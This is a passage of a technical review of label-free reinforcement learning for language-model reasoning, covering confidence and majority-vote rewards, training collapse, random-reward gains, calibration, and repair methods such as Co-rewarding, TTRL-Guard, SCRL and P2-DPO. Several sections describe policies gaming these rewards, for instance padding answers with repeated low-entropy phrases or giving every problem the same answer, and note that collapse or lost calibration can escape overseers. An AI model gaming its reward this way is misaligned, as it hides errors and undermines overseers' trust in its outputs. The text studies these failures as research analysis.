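The base model peaked about a third of the way through the 7,500 problems, and the instruction-tuned model got worse from the start. Other rewards did more damage to the base model, whose training collapsed before update 20 when the reward was average log-probability and before update 40 when it was token entropy.

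Some models did better. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pretraining, still scored well above where it started after 80 updates with all three rewards. Qwen3-4B, trained on token entropy, improved from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500, but its score on the harder AIME 2025 fell from 50.0% to 30.8%.

Zhang and colleagues then separated right answers from correctly formatted ones. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B gave 291 right answers on MATH500, but 31 of them were in the wrong format and earned no credit. After 20 updates it gave 289 right answers, and only one was in the wrong format. Its score rose by 28 problems while the number of right answers fell by two. After 40 updates the number of right answers was down to 261. (The paper's text says 235, but that is the number of wrong answers in its own breakdown.)

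They attribute both the gain and the decline to words such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps". The policy tends to be uncertain when it writes these words, so a confidence reward discourages them. One test problem is to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. The correct answer is −13x + 3. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found this answer but kept rechecking it and reached the length limit without submitting it. After 40 updates with token entropy as the reward, it gave a short, correct solution. After 80 updates, it set up the sum correctly but added 5 + 7 − 12 − 8 − 5 as −5 instead of −13, and submitted −5x + 3 without checking.

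To explain why instruction-tuned models gain so little, Zhang et al. blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in several proportions. Blends that started with an entropy of about 0.49 or more improved, while those at 0.44 or less barely did. They conclude that training helps when initial entropy is high. He et al. disagree, because base models in their experiments started with higher entropy than fine-tuned ones and collapsed sooner. Both findings may be right. A base model has more formatting errors to fix, so it gains more at first, but if its preferences are also less accurate, it will fail sooner.

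### Five rewards on one model

He et al. compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings separately for each. They trained the model on DAPO, normally with 64 problems per update and eight responses per problem.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Ruling out unlikely tokens | Slow decline |
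| Sequence probability | A high product of token probabilities | Ever shorter answers |
| Token entropy | Little uncertainty per token, on average | Repetition |
| Average log-probability | Likely tokens, on average | Repetition |

Using sequence probability as the reward favours short answers because each extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token response gets a reward of 0.12 and a 200-token response gets less than a billionth.

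Averaging over tokens removes this penalty on length but lets the policy raise its reward by padding. Suppose a 20-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5, for a reward of −0.5. If the policy then repeats a phrase for another 80 tokens, at an entropy of 0.01 each, the reward rises to about −0.11. He et al. suggest correcting sequence probability for length, for instance by using the average log-probability. But average log-probability was another of their five rewards, and it led to repetition.

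Majority voting and self-certainty lasted longest, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. He et al. think that voting avoids these problems because it scores the final answer rather than individual tokens, and that self-certainty pushes the model less strongly than raising probabilities directly.

Raising the sampling temperature to 1.2 delayed collapse with the entropy and probability rewards, but with the self-certainty reward it kept the policy from converging and lowered its accuracy.

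He and colleagues conclude that every reward of this kind eventually fails. They tested this most thoroughly for majority voting, where the most stable settings only delayed collapse to about 1,000 updates. Their case is weaker for self-certainty. Their proof sketch for rewards other than majority voting assumes that a more probable response earns a higher reward, which isn't always true of self-certainty, as the torn policy in the first table shows. Training on self-certainty also didn't collapse when they added a KL penalty, though accuracy barely improved. However, the declines in *No Free Lunch* happened with a KL penalty.

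### Training on one problem at a time

He et al. trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, using average log-probability as the reward. On three of these problems, training did more than strengthen the model's initial preference. The model's default answer, which it gives when it always picks the most likely token, changed from wrong to right on two of them and from right to wrong on the third. On the two that improved, the most confident of the eight sampled responses was usually right, even while the default answer was still wrong. On the third, the most confident response alternated between right and wrong.

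They then picked six problems on which the model's most confident response was mostly wrong, trained the model on each one separately, and tested it on two problems outside the training data. Its answers to both went from wrong to right, so reinforcing a wrong answer to one problem can still help with another. But the two test problems were the ones that had improved in the earlier runs, so He and colleagues already knew that more confidence would correct them. The experiment shows that confidence spreads from one problem to others, but not how often this helps.

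The spread seems to matter less with few problems, as in the small majority-vote runs that stayed stable. He et al. also tried majority votes on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, and accuracy rose and held steady on both AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. They think this helps explain why much of the work on such rewards, including RENT, trains on small test sets.

He et al. forecast a base model's gains from ordinary training by measuring how soon majority-vote rewards stop matching an answer key, which they call the *Model Collapse Step*. This measure predicted gains on AIME 2024 better than a common alternative, which compares how many problems a model solves in 256 attempts with how many it solves in one. The alternative also fails on multiple-choice questions, where enough guesses will include the right answer. However, three of the seven models tested collapsed by update 22, and the other four lasted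 past update 110. Much of the correlation between collapse step and gains may come from the gap between these two groups, so the measure may be less useful for choosing between similar models.

### Would any reward have worked?

Most of these experiments used Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) found that some of those models improve under almost any reward. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, rewarding wrong answers raised it by about 24, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. If a model improves even under random rewards, its improvement under a confidence reward is not evidence that confidence picks out good responses.

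Random rewards should not push a policy in any particular direction, so Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one batch can change a token's probability. They argue that clipping favours whatever the model already tended to do, which for Qwen includes reasoning in the style of computer code. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a toy problem with two actions that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, did not. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, so random and confidence rewards may work partly in the same way.

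Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame memorised test questions instead. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model could do this for any problem on a newer test. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made it worse.

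A review of this literature, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), treats the question as open. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, but some work has found gains in models outside the Qwen family. Pretraining clearly matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one trained on just 5 billion more tokens. Their outcomes differed even though both were then trained on identical responses with identical random rewards.

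Results from Prabhudesai and colleagues partly support confidence rewards. Averaged over five tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 50.2% before training, 52.8% after random rewards, 52.8% after formatting rewards and 57.7% after RENT. Rewarding confidence therefore improved scores more than random or formatting rewards did. Memorisation could still explain part of this extra gain. A model is probably most confident in answers it has seen before, so a confidence reward would bring them out more effectively than a random one.

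The Llama results are better evidence. RENT raised Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score on a set of AMC problems from 22.1% to 33.9%, while the formatting reward raised it only to 26.5%. When Wu and colleagues gave the base version of this model the first 60% of each AMC problem, it couldn't complete any of them. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from memorised questions, although RENT trained the model on the same problems it was tested on.

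The results are less encouraging on newer questions from AIME 2025, which Zhang and colleagues included because none of their models had seen it in pretraining. After 80 updates, no model with a score on that test had improved by more than one problem, and several had got worse.

Under-reported starting scores also exaggerate some gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, three of them about confidence rewards, and found that they under-reported how well the models did before training. A better prompt might have achieved part of the improvement without any training. A stronger test would train one model on confidence and another on random rewards, using new problems like Wu and colleagues' arithmetic, and compare both with the model's best score before training.

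### Confidence as a filter

Developers can also use confidence to choose which examples to train on. Kulkarni (2025), in *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, tried this with a three-billion-parameter model that reads product photographs and fills in details such as a suitcase's type of lock. Fine-tuning on 627 labels from GPT-4o-mini, a larger model, gave an accuracy of 75.1%. Kulkarni then measured the model's confidence by how often its answers agreed, rather than by token probability. The model answered each question about 5,000 unlabelled products seven times, and Kulkarni kept the questions on which more than half of the answers agreed.

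Training the model to imitate the responses that gave the most common answer lowered its accuracy to 66.5%. DPO with the same filter, using responses with the most common answer as chosen and the others as rejected, raised accuracy to 85.7%. Kulkarni checked both results against 7,145 manually verified labels, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Imitation's accuracy rose to 78.5% with 1,000 products, but fell to 75.5% with 2,000 and kept falling as more were added. DPO improved with every increase. Kulkarni suggests that the small model's responses were too similar, so imitating them concentrated its probability on a few patterns and reinforced its early mistakes. DPO may have avoided this partly because it skips questions on which all seven responses agree, since there is nothing to reject, whereas imitation trains on all seven, right or wrong. DPO also compares the policy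 with a fixed copy of the fine-tuned model.

Raising the filter's threshold above 0.5 didn't help DPO. Accuracy was 83.0% with a threshold of 0.3, 85.7% with 0.5, 83.1% with 0.7 and 82.5% with 0.8. With seven responses and a threshold of 0.8, only questions with exactly six matching answers produce a pair, so little data remains. Kulkarni needed correct labels to find the best threshold, so the filter depends more on outside information than it appears to.

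*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for training with few labels, drops the questions on which the model is most confident, because the model has probably mastered them. Questions with intermediate confidence are used for training without labels, and people label the most uncertain ones. A confident mistake would then stay out of the training data, but nobody would correct it either. To set the cut-offs, people also label a small sample of questions across the whole range of confidence, which shows how often the model is confidently wrong.

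### What happens to calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Confidence can be measured from token probabilities, or the model can state it in its response. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

Reinforcement learning makes calibration worse even when the reward comes from an answer key. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found calibration errors above 0.3 in every base model it tested on mathematics, mostly because the models were overconfident, and reinforcement learning on verified answers made them more overconfident. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that GRPO raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses. Adding a term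 to the training objective that pushed entropy down increased overconfidence and worsened calibration compared with plain GRPO, while a term that pushed entropy up improved both. All these runs used an answer key, so the difference came from the entropy term. A reward based on confidence alone also pushes entropy down, but without an answer key, so it probably harms calibration at least as much.

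Prabhudesai and colleagues point out that confidence and accuracy rose together during RENT training, but these averages don't show whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, with an average confidence of 0.80 on the right answers and 0.50 on the wrong ones. After training it gets 65 right, with 0.98 on the right answers and 0.97 on the wrong ones. Accuracy and confidence have both gone up, yet confidence has become almost useless for finding mistakes. With enough labelled answers, overseers could calibrate the model by rescaling its confidence to about 65% on every answer, but they still wouldn't know which answers to check.

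Instruction-tuned models may be poorly calibrated even before this training begins. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and training on human preferences make them less so, even when accuracy improves. This could be another reason self-certainty training failed on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

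*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes a way to improve training with verified answers. The model states its confidence along with each answer, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.04 at 20%, while the penalty for a right answer at 90% is 0.01. The paper proves that this reward favours answers that are both accurate and well calibrated. But the score depends on knowing whether each answer is right. If a majority vote among the model's own answers supplied that information, the model would learn to predict how often its answers match the majority.

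## Rephrased questions and slowly updated teachers

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries to weaken the self-reinforcing loop in majority voting by taking the labels from a slightly different source. Version I uses the policy's answers to a reworded question, and version II uses a slowly updated copy of the policy.

### Version I: two wordings of one question

Before training, Qwen3-32B, which is larger than any of the models being trained, rewrites every problem with new wording and a new setting but the same mathematics and answer. The shirt problem might become "A choir has 40 singers after losing 20% of its members. How many did it have before?" At each training step, the model being trained answers each version eight times. The majority answer to the choir question becomes the pseudo-label for the responses to the shirt question, and vice versa.

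Swapping labels doesn't in itself make more of them correct. Suppose the shirt vote is five to three for 48, which is wrong, and the choir vote is six to two for 50, which is right. Ordinary voting gives one wrong label and one right one, and so does swapping:

| Wording | Votes for 50 and 48 | Label after the swap | Advantage of each 50 | Advantage of each 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 3 and 5 | 50 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
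| Choir | 6 and 2 | 48 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

The three shirt responses that end in 50 have a total advantage of +3.87, and the six choir responses that end in 50 have a total of −3.46. If what the policy learns from one wording carries over to the other, these nearly cancel, leaving a slight push towards 50. Ordinary voting would leave an equally slight push towards 48. Swapping therefore favours the answer with the more one-sided vote, which helps if the model is more consistent when it is right than when it is wrong. Swapping also stops the majority answer to either wording from reinforcing itself while the two disagree.

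This works only if the two wordings produce different errors. The mistake in the shirt problem is to take 20% of the smaller number, and rewording the problem to be about a choir doesn't make that mistake less likely. If five of the eight choir responses also end in 48, both labels are 48, and every response gets the same reward as under ordinary voting. After more training, both wordings produce 48 every time, and their agreement looks like evidence that 48 is correct.

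Rephrasing a question catches more errors when the two wordings share fewer of them. Suppose the vote on each wording is wrong for 30% of problems. If the errors were independent, both votes would be wrong on 9% of problems, often with different answers. If the errors were always the same, both votes would be wrong on 30%, and rephrasing would catch none of them.

Extra votes don't help with shared errors either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ways a label can be wrong. The policy's most common answer may be wrong, or a different answer may happen to win the vote in a small sample. Sampling more responses fixes only the second problem. The paper's error bound also contains a term for wrong labels that may not shrink as the training data grow. Yang and colleagues make the broader point that feedback becomes more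 vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. In version I, a different model writes the second question, but the same policy answers it.

Under version I, the model can also earn reward by giving every problem the same answer, because its answers to the two wordings then always agree. In the experiments, version I stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, a set of 14,109 English problems from DAPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the MATH rewrites differed more from their originals. Rewriting increased sentence complexity by 9% on MATH and 4% on DAPO-14k, according to another model's ratings. That difference seems small for an explanation of the collapse. DAPO's problems are also harder, and live votes tend to collapse on hard problems.

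Some of version I's gain comes from having twice as many questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the original MATH problems alone, and on both wordings with each labelled by its own vote. Accuracy on GSM8K was 89.8% with the originals, 93.5% with both wordings, and 93.7% when the labels were also swapped. On MATH500 the figures were 79.8%, 80.2% and 81.2%. Swapping did seem to make training steadier, since the votes' accuracy held up in version I but fell sharply under ordinary voting, especially on harder problems.

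The rephraser has to be competent, but it need not be larger than the policy. With Qwen3-8B as the rephraser, accuracy was 92.7% on GSM8K and 79.2% on MATH500. Qwen3-1.7B successfully rewrote only 2,060 of the 7,500 problems, and accuracy fell to 87.4% and 78.2%.

### Version II: a teacher that lags behind

In version II, the labels come from a *teacher*, which starts as a copy of the policy. At each step, every weight in the teacher moves a little towards the matching weight in the policy:

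new teacher = α · old teacher + (1 − α) · current policy

The teacher is an exponential moving average of the policy. It answers each question eight times, and its majority answer becomes the pseudo-label for the policy's eight responses. The teacher also serves as the reference model for the KL penalty, so the penalty pulls the policy towards a model that keeps changing.

The lag depends on α. Suppose one of the policy's weights jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. With α = 0.99, the teacher's weight is 0.01 after one step, 0.10 after ten, 0.50 after 69 and 0.63 after 100. With α = 0.9999, it reaches 0.50 after about 6,900 steps.

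Zhang and colleagues raise α from 0.99 to 0.9999 over a run, so the teacher follows the policy early in training but has almost stopped changing by the end. (Their printed formula ends at 1, which would stop the teacher completely, but the difference is negligible over a few hundred steps.) In a 300-step run, the original model still contributes about 22% of the final teacher, and the policy's weights from the last 100 steps contribute only about 9%. If the policy's weights moved in a straight line at constant speed, the teacher would be about 90 steps behind at step 150 and about 210 steps behind at step 300.

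As with labels fixed before training, the model can no longer easily earn reward by answering 0 to every problem. A sudden switch to 0 would also make the reward drop instead of jump, so overseers could notice it without an answer key.

### Results on MATH and DAPO-14k

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Each step used 128 problems, and runs lasted about 200 steps on MATH and 300 on DAPO-14k. Training on self-certainty or token entropy collapsed across models on both sets, and majority voting collapsed in several cases. Version II stayed stable throughout. Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on DAPO-14k, had these accuracies (in percent):

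| Training signal | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 71.2 | 26.2 | 21.1 |
| Answer key | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 |
| Self-certainty | 68.4 | 44.8 | 35.4 |
| Token entropy | 76.6 | 82.8 | 43.4 |
| Majority vote | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 |
| Co-rewarding, version I | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Co-rewarding, version II | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 |

The scores for self-certainty, entropy and majority voting come from before those runs collapsed. After the collapse, all three models scored 2.8% on MATH500. The majority-vote model's scores barely changed on CRUX, a test of reasoning about code (53.0% to 52.8%), and on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro (51.1% to 50.2%). The self-certainty model fell from 50.1% to 8.1% on CRUX. Collapse under majority voting seems mainly to affect the final boxed answer in mathematics, so an overseer who tested only other skills would have missed it.

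Version II's lead over the answer key on GSM8K is less impressive than it looks, because the untrained model seems to have failed GSM8K mostly by presenting its answers badly. It solved 71% of competition problems but only 26% of GSM8K's grade-school ones. The answer key was clearly better on MATH500 and AMC. The teacher also helped little where majority voting worked well. After training on MATH, the same model scored 78.0% on MATH500 with version II and 77.4% with voting, and voting was slightly ahead on GSM8K.

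Zhang and colleagues also trained with a frozen teacher to test whether the teacher needs to be updated. On DAPO-14k with Qwen3-4B-Base, the frozen teacher's labels stayed about 25% correct, while the updated teacher's labels improved steadily. Majority-vote labels improved briefly and then fell to almost 0% correct. The updated teacher starts with the same mistakes as the frozen one, so it must have stopped making some of them as the policy improved. Part of that improvement may be better formatting, since a wrongly formatted answer can also make a label wrong.

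With Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-14k, accuracy on MATH500 was 72.4% before training, 78.0% with the frozen teacher and 80.6% with the moving one. On GSM8K, the frozen teacher reached 88.4% and the moving one 94.0%. The 2.6-point gap on MATH500 is only 13 problems, but the moving teacher scored higher on MATH500, GSM8K and AMC for both models and both training sets in this comparison. Shafayat and colleagues, by contrast, had found that stored labels did as well as a live vote. Both results can be true if updating the labels helps only when the updates don't also lead to collapse.

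The evidence for stability covers only about three passes through DAPO-14k, and by the end of them the teacher has almost stopped changing. A much longer run with α kept at 0.99 would be a harder test. Zhang and colleagues also combined the two versions, using the teacher's answers to one wording of a question to label the policy's answers to the other. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH500 to 79.2%, but the teacher and policy could still share a misconception that affects their answers to both wordings.

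### Repairs that use only the model's own responses

Version I adds a little outside information, because another model determines which questions should have the same answer. Version II and three later methods add none. The later methods change how heavily training relies on the majority vote.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) introduced TTRL-Guard in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They tracked individual problems during majority-vote training and found that on many, the right answer won some early votes and then disappeared. Their warning sign is the *flip rate*, the share of recent steps at which a problem's majority answer changed. Measuring it requires no answer key. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH500, the right answer made up 41.1% of responses while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after the flip rate fell.

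TTRL-Guard reduces the reward while the majority answer keeps changing, and gives a small reward to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes. Once the votes on a contested problem have settled strongly on one answer, it randomly skips some updates on that problem. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 42.3% with ordinary voting to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 24.1% to 29.2% for the Llama model.

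Lin and colleagues also report that TTRL-Guard cut the share of problems on which the Llama model got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. The size of this damage is uncertain because their figures seem to conflict. Under ordinary voting, accuracy on these problems fell by an average of 63 percentage points on MATH500. A drop that large on more than half of the problems should have lowered overall accuracy by over 30 points, since no other large group improved. Yet their main results show overall accuracy rising from 43.9% to 52.1%. The figures may come from different points in training.

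The method also needs the right answer to get a substantial share of the votes early on. Lin and colleagues find it most useful on problems that the model initially gets right 30% to 70% of the time. If 48 wins every vote on the shirt problem from the start, the flip rate stays at zero. TTRL-Guard then reduces the reward slightly, as it does for any problem whose majority never changes, but training still favours 48.

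*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCRL, a method that addresses weak majorities. GRPO reinforces each response in a weak majority more strongly than each response in a large one. If 4 of 32 responses share the winning answer, each has an advantage of +2.65, compared with +0.77 if 20 of 32 share it. SCRL therefore accepts a majority answer as a positive label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalises answers that have under 12.5% of the votes and at least average token entropy, because rare and uncertain answers are usually wrong.

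With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 32 votes per problem, SCRL raised average accuracy on five tests from 41.6% to 49.3%. More than two thirds of that gain came from Minerva, a set of physics-based problems on which ordinary voting reached 14.5% accuracy and then fell, while SCRL reached 41.6%. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 16.8% to 26.9%, a gain of about three problems out of 30.

The smaller Qwen2.5-3B did worse on Minerva with SCRL than with ordinary voting (29.5% against 31.6%). Its answers were so scattered, partly because correct answers were written in different ways, that the filter often gave no positive label. In tests that removed one part of SCRL at a time, removing the penalties lowered accuracy the most. This model's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 8.4% to 1.2% without the penalties and to 3.9% without the filter.

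SCRL would have avoided the mistake in the earlier example, where a wrong answer led the right one by 40% to 35%. It wouldn't help with the shirt problem, because 48 has 62.5% of the votes and a lead of 25 points.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SCOPE, which chooses labels by a vote that gives more weight to confident responses. To measure confidence, SCOPE splits each response into steps, measures how concentrated the policy's token probabilities are within each step, and averages over the steps. An answer from two confident responses can then beat an answer from three less confident ones. SCOPE also divides the responses into subgroups and labels each subgroup from its own random resample of the whole pool, so a close vote can produce different labels for different subgroups.

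On Qwen3-8B, SCOPE raised average accuracy on four tests from 58.2% to 62.2%. But when Lin and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it averaged 42.0%, slightly below ordinary voting. Wang and colleagues also tested version I of Co-rewarding on Qwen3-8B, where it averaged 52.5%, well below ordinary voting.

Weighting votes by confidence corrects errors only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In the shirt problem, the policy was more confident in the response ending in 48. If the other responses were similar, the weighting would raise the share for 48 from 63% to 67%.

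### Adding verified examples

*Less Data Approximates More* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents HyTuning, a method that uses outside information throughout training. HyTuning rewards the model for self-certainty on 3,000 unlabelled questions and also trains it to imitate 100 worked solutions whose answers are known to be correct. The main experiments are on cybersecurity, where expert labels are scarce.

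On questions with a verified solution, HyTuning decides how much to trust self-certainty by checking whether the policy's reasoning builds up support for its answer:

gain = average over steps of max(0, log p(answer after this step) − log p(answer before it))

If the gain is near zero, training mostly imitates the verified solution. As the gain grows, the self-certainty reward gets more weight, up to a fixed limit. In ratings by four experts, low gain indicated poorly supported conclusions, but high gain didn't reliably indicate good reasoning. Faulty reasoning can also produce high gain, as in the shirt problem, where "20% of 40 is 8, so the old price was 40 + 8" makes 48 more probable at every step.

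Imitation would push the policy towards the answer 50 if the shirt problem were among the 100 verified examples. If it were instead one of the 3,000 unlabelled questions, the policy would be trained on self-certainty alone, except that a random 5% of these questions also receive dummy targets for regularization. The verified examples can correct a misconception on the unlabelled questions only if what the policy learns from the examples generalizes to them.

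There is some evidence that it does. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 39.8% on three cybersecurity tests and MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Training it to imitate the 100 solutions raised the average to 47.8%, training on self-certainty alone raised it to 49.4%, and HyTuning raised it to 54.1%. Weighting the two objectives equally instead of using the gain did worse than self-certainty training without the imitation part, so adding correct examples isn't enough if training combines them badly with the internal signal.

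Confidence also remained more useful for finding errors after HyTuning than after self-certainty training. Ma and colleagues scored the errors among each model's most confident answers on CyberMetric, a 500-question cybersecurity test, using a confidence measure that training had not rewarded (lower scores are better). Between the most confident 20% of answers and the top 5%, the score rose from 24.9 to 28.3 with self-certainty training but fell from 17.2 to 6.8 with HyTuning. However, the top 5% is only 25 answers, and four of HyTuning's were still wrong.

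## Attention maps as the source of preference pairs

A vision-language model answers questions about images. It divides an image into a grid of patches, turns them into tokens, and attends to them as it writes. The attention weights from the answer to the patches form a map of the image, brightest where the weights are highest. In June 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues used such maps in *P2-DPO* to build preference pairs without human labels. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, statements that the image doesn't support. They had noticed that a model often attends to the right part of an image even when its answer is wrong, and reasoned that a closer look at that part might correct the answer.

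### From a map to a pair

A frozen copy of the original model, the reference model, produces all the pairs. Its prompt tells it to locate the relevant region before answering, which makes the map more focused. The method averages the attention weights over heads and then searches the map with windows of several sizes. For each size, it finds the window with the most attention and computes

sharpness = (attention in the window − average attention in neighbouring windows) / number of patches in the window

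If the best four-patch window contains 0.30 of the attention and its neighbours average 0.10, its sharpness is 0.05. If the best nine-patch window contains 0.42 and its neighbours average 0.24, its sharpness is 0.02, so the method crops the image to the four-patch window.

The reference model then answers the question twice. Its answer from the original image and the crop becomes the chosen response, and its answer from the original image with the cropped region partly erased becomes the rejected one. DPO trains the policy to prefer the chosen response when given only the original image. An extra loss term makes the chosen response more probable when the crop is present than when the region is erased.

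Zhang and colleagues add pairs that don't depend on attention. In these, the chosen response comes from the clean image and the rejected one from a copy with random noise.

### When the map marks the wrong object

Suppose a photograph shows a white cup beside a laptop and a larger red cup in the foreground. The question is "What colour is the cup next to the laptop?", and the model attends mostly to the red cup. The sharpest window falls there, so the crop enlarges the red cup and the reference model answers "red". In the degraded image the red cup has faded, so the model may attend to the other cup and answer "white". In the resulting pair, "red" is chosen and "white" is rejected. The extra loss term ties the wrong answer more closely to the red cup.

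The method has two safeguards, but neither is likely to catch this error. The first is a filter that drops a pair if either response is not fluent or if the reference model finds one response much more probable than the other. The answers "red" and "white" could easily pass it. The second compares the crop with the whole image using CLIP, a separate model that scores how well an image matches a text. If the crop matches the question better, the pair's weight rises from 0.5 towards 0.7, and if it matches worse, the weight falls towards 0.3. A close-up of a red cup matches a question about a cup quite well, so the bad pair would probably gain weight. CLIP does provide external feedback, although Zhang and colleagues describe their method as free of it. But it is better at detecting a crop of an unrelated object, such as the curtains, than a crop of the wrong cup.

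### Results

Zhang and colleagues took images and questions from RLHF-V, a human preference dataset, and ignored the human labels. For comparison, they also trained each model with DPO on the human-labelled pairs. POPE consists of questions about whether particular objects are in an image, and its F1 score combines precision and recall. HallusionBench tests finer distinctions. The AMBER column gives the percentage of image descriptions that contain a hallucination, so lower is better.

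| Model | Training | POPE | HallusionBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 85.1 | 48.2 | 36.4 |
| | Human pairs | 86.4 | 51.3 | 34.5 |
| | P2-DPO | 87.4 | 55.6 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 88.0 | 58.1 | 39.1 |
| | Human pairs | 88.5 | 59.1 | 39.5 |
| | P2-DPO | 89.0 | 58.6 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 86.9 | 61.0 | 29.0 |
| | Human pairs | 87.2 | 62.6 | 29.3 |
| | P2-DPO | 88.2 | 65.2 | 24.9 |

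The attention-based pairs explain only part of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues removed the noise pairs, LLaVA scored 85.3 on POPE, almost the same as before training, and 33.6% on AMBER. With only the noise pairs, it scored 85.8 on POPE and 34.7% on AMBER. The two sets worked much better together.

### How often is the crop right?

Zhang and colleagues didn't count how often the crop contained the object that the question was about. Their closest test compared CLIP scores for the crop and the whole image on 500 random examples. The attention crop scored 22% higher than the whole image on average, while a crop from a low-attention region scored 7% lower. The smallest improvement from an attention crop was 6%, so by this measure none was worse than the whole image, which is surprising for a random sample. The test shows that attention finds something related to the question, but low-attention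 regions are often background, and a close-up of the red cup would also pass.

Qwen3-Max, a stronger language model, checked the labels by comparing the responses in all 5,733 pairs against good and bad answers written by people. It judged 510 pairs invalid, either because the chosen response resembled the bad answer or because it was worse than the rejected one. The filter removed 236 of these, leaving 274 invalid pairs among the 5,446 used for training, or about 5%. The true share of unhelpful labels may be higher, because a pair counted as valid if both responses were equally mediocre.

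Models often answer wrongly even when their attention falls on the right part of the image. TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, includes boxes that mark where each answer appears. Zhang and colleagues divided the average attention inside the box by the average outside it. Before training, LLaVA still got a third of its answers wrong on questions where this ratio was above 14.

### One round or several

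Because the labeller is frozen, the red-cup error doesn't spread to new labels. It could spread if developers used the trained model as the reference for a second round. That model would be more likely to answer "red", and its attention to the red cup might also have grown. If the window at the cup held 0.40 of the attention and its neighbours averaged 0.08, its sharpness would rise from 0.05 to 0.08. The method would then crop the same cup again, and the first round's mistake would affect the second round's labels. Correct crops could become sharper in the same way, so the outcome would depend on how often the original maps were right. Zhang and colleagues ran only one round, so we don't know how quickly such errors would build up.

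### Does attention explain the answer?

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights show why a model gave its answer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this mainly on recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word after another. They argued that if attention explained a prediction, it should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing it should change the prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was only about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one negative review, the network attended to the word "waste", but shifting the attention to "was" did not change the prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found that attention weights predict importance only noisily.

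Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing those weights by hand breaks the model being tested. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. For a fairer test, they trained complete networks to copy the original networks' predictions while attending to different words, and found that the new networks could be just as accurate.

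But the altered networks' attention was less useful in a different model. Wiegreffe and Pinter used each network's attention to weight the words for a simpler model that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this model reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original attention, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the altered attention. The original network had therefore learned something real about which words matter, even though its attention wasn't the only possible explanation. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) argues that both sides are partly right, because attention is interpretable in some settings and not in others.

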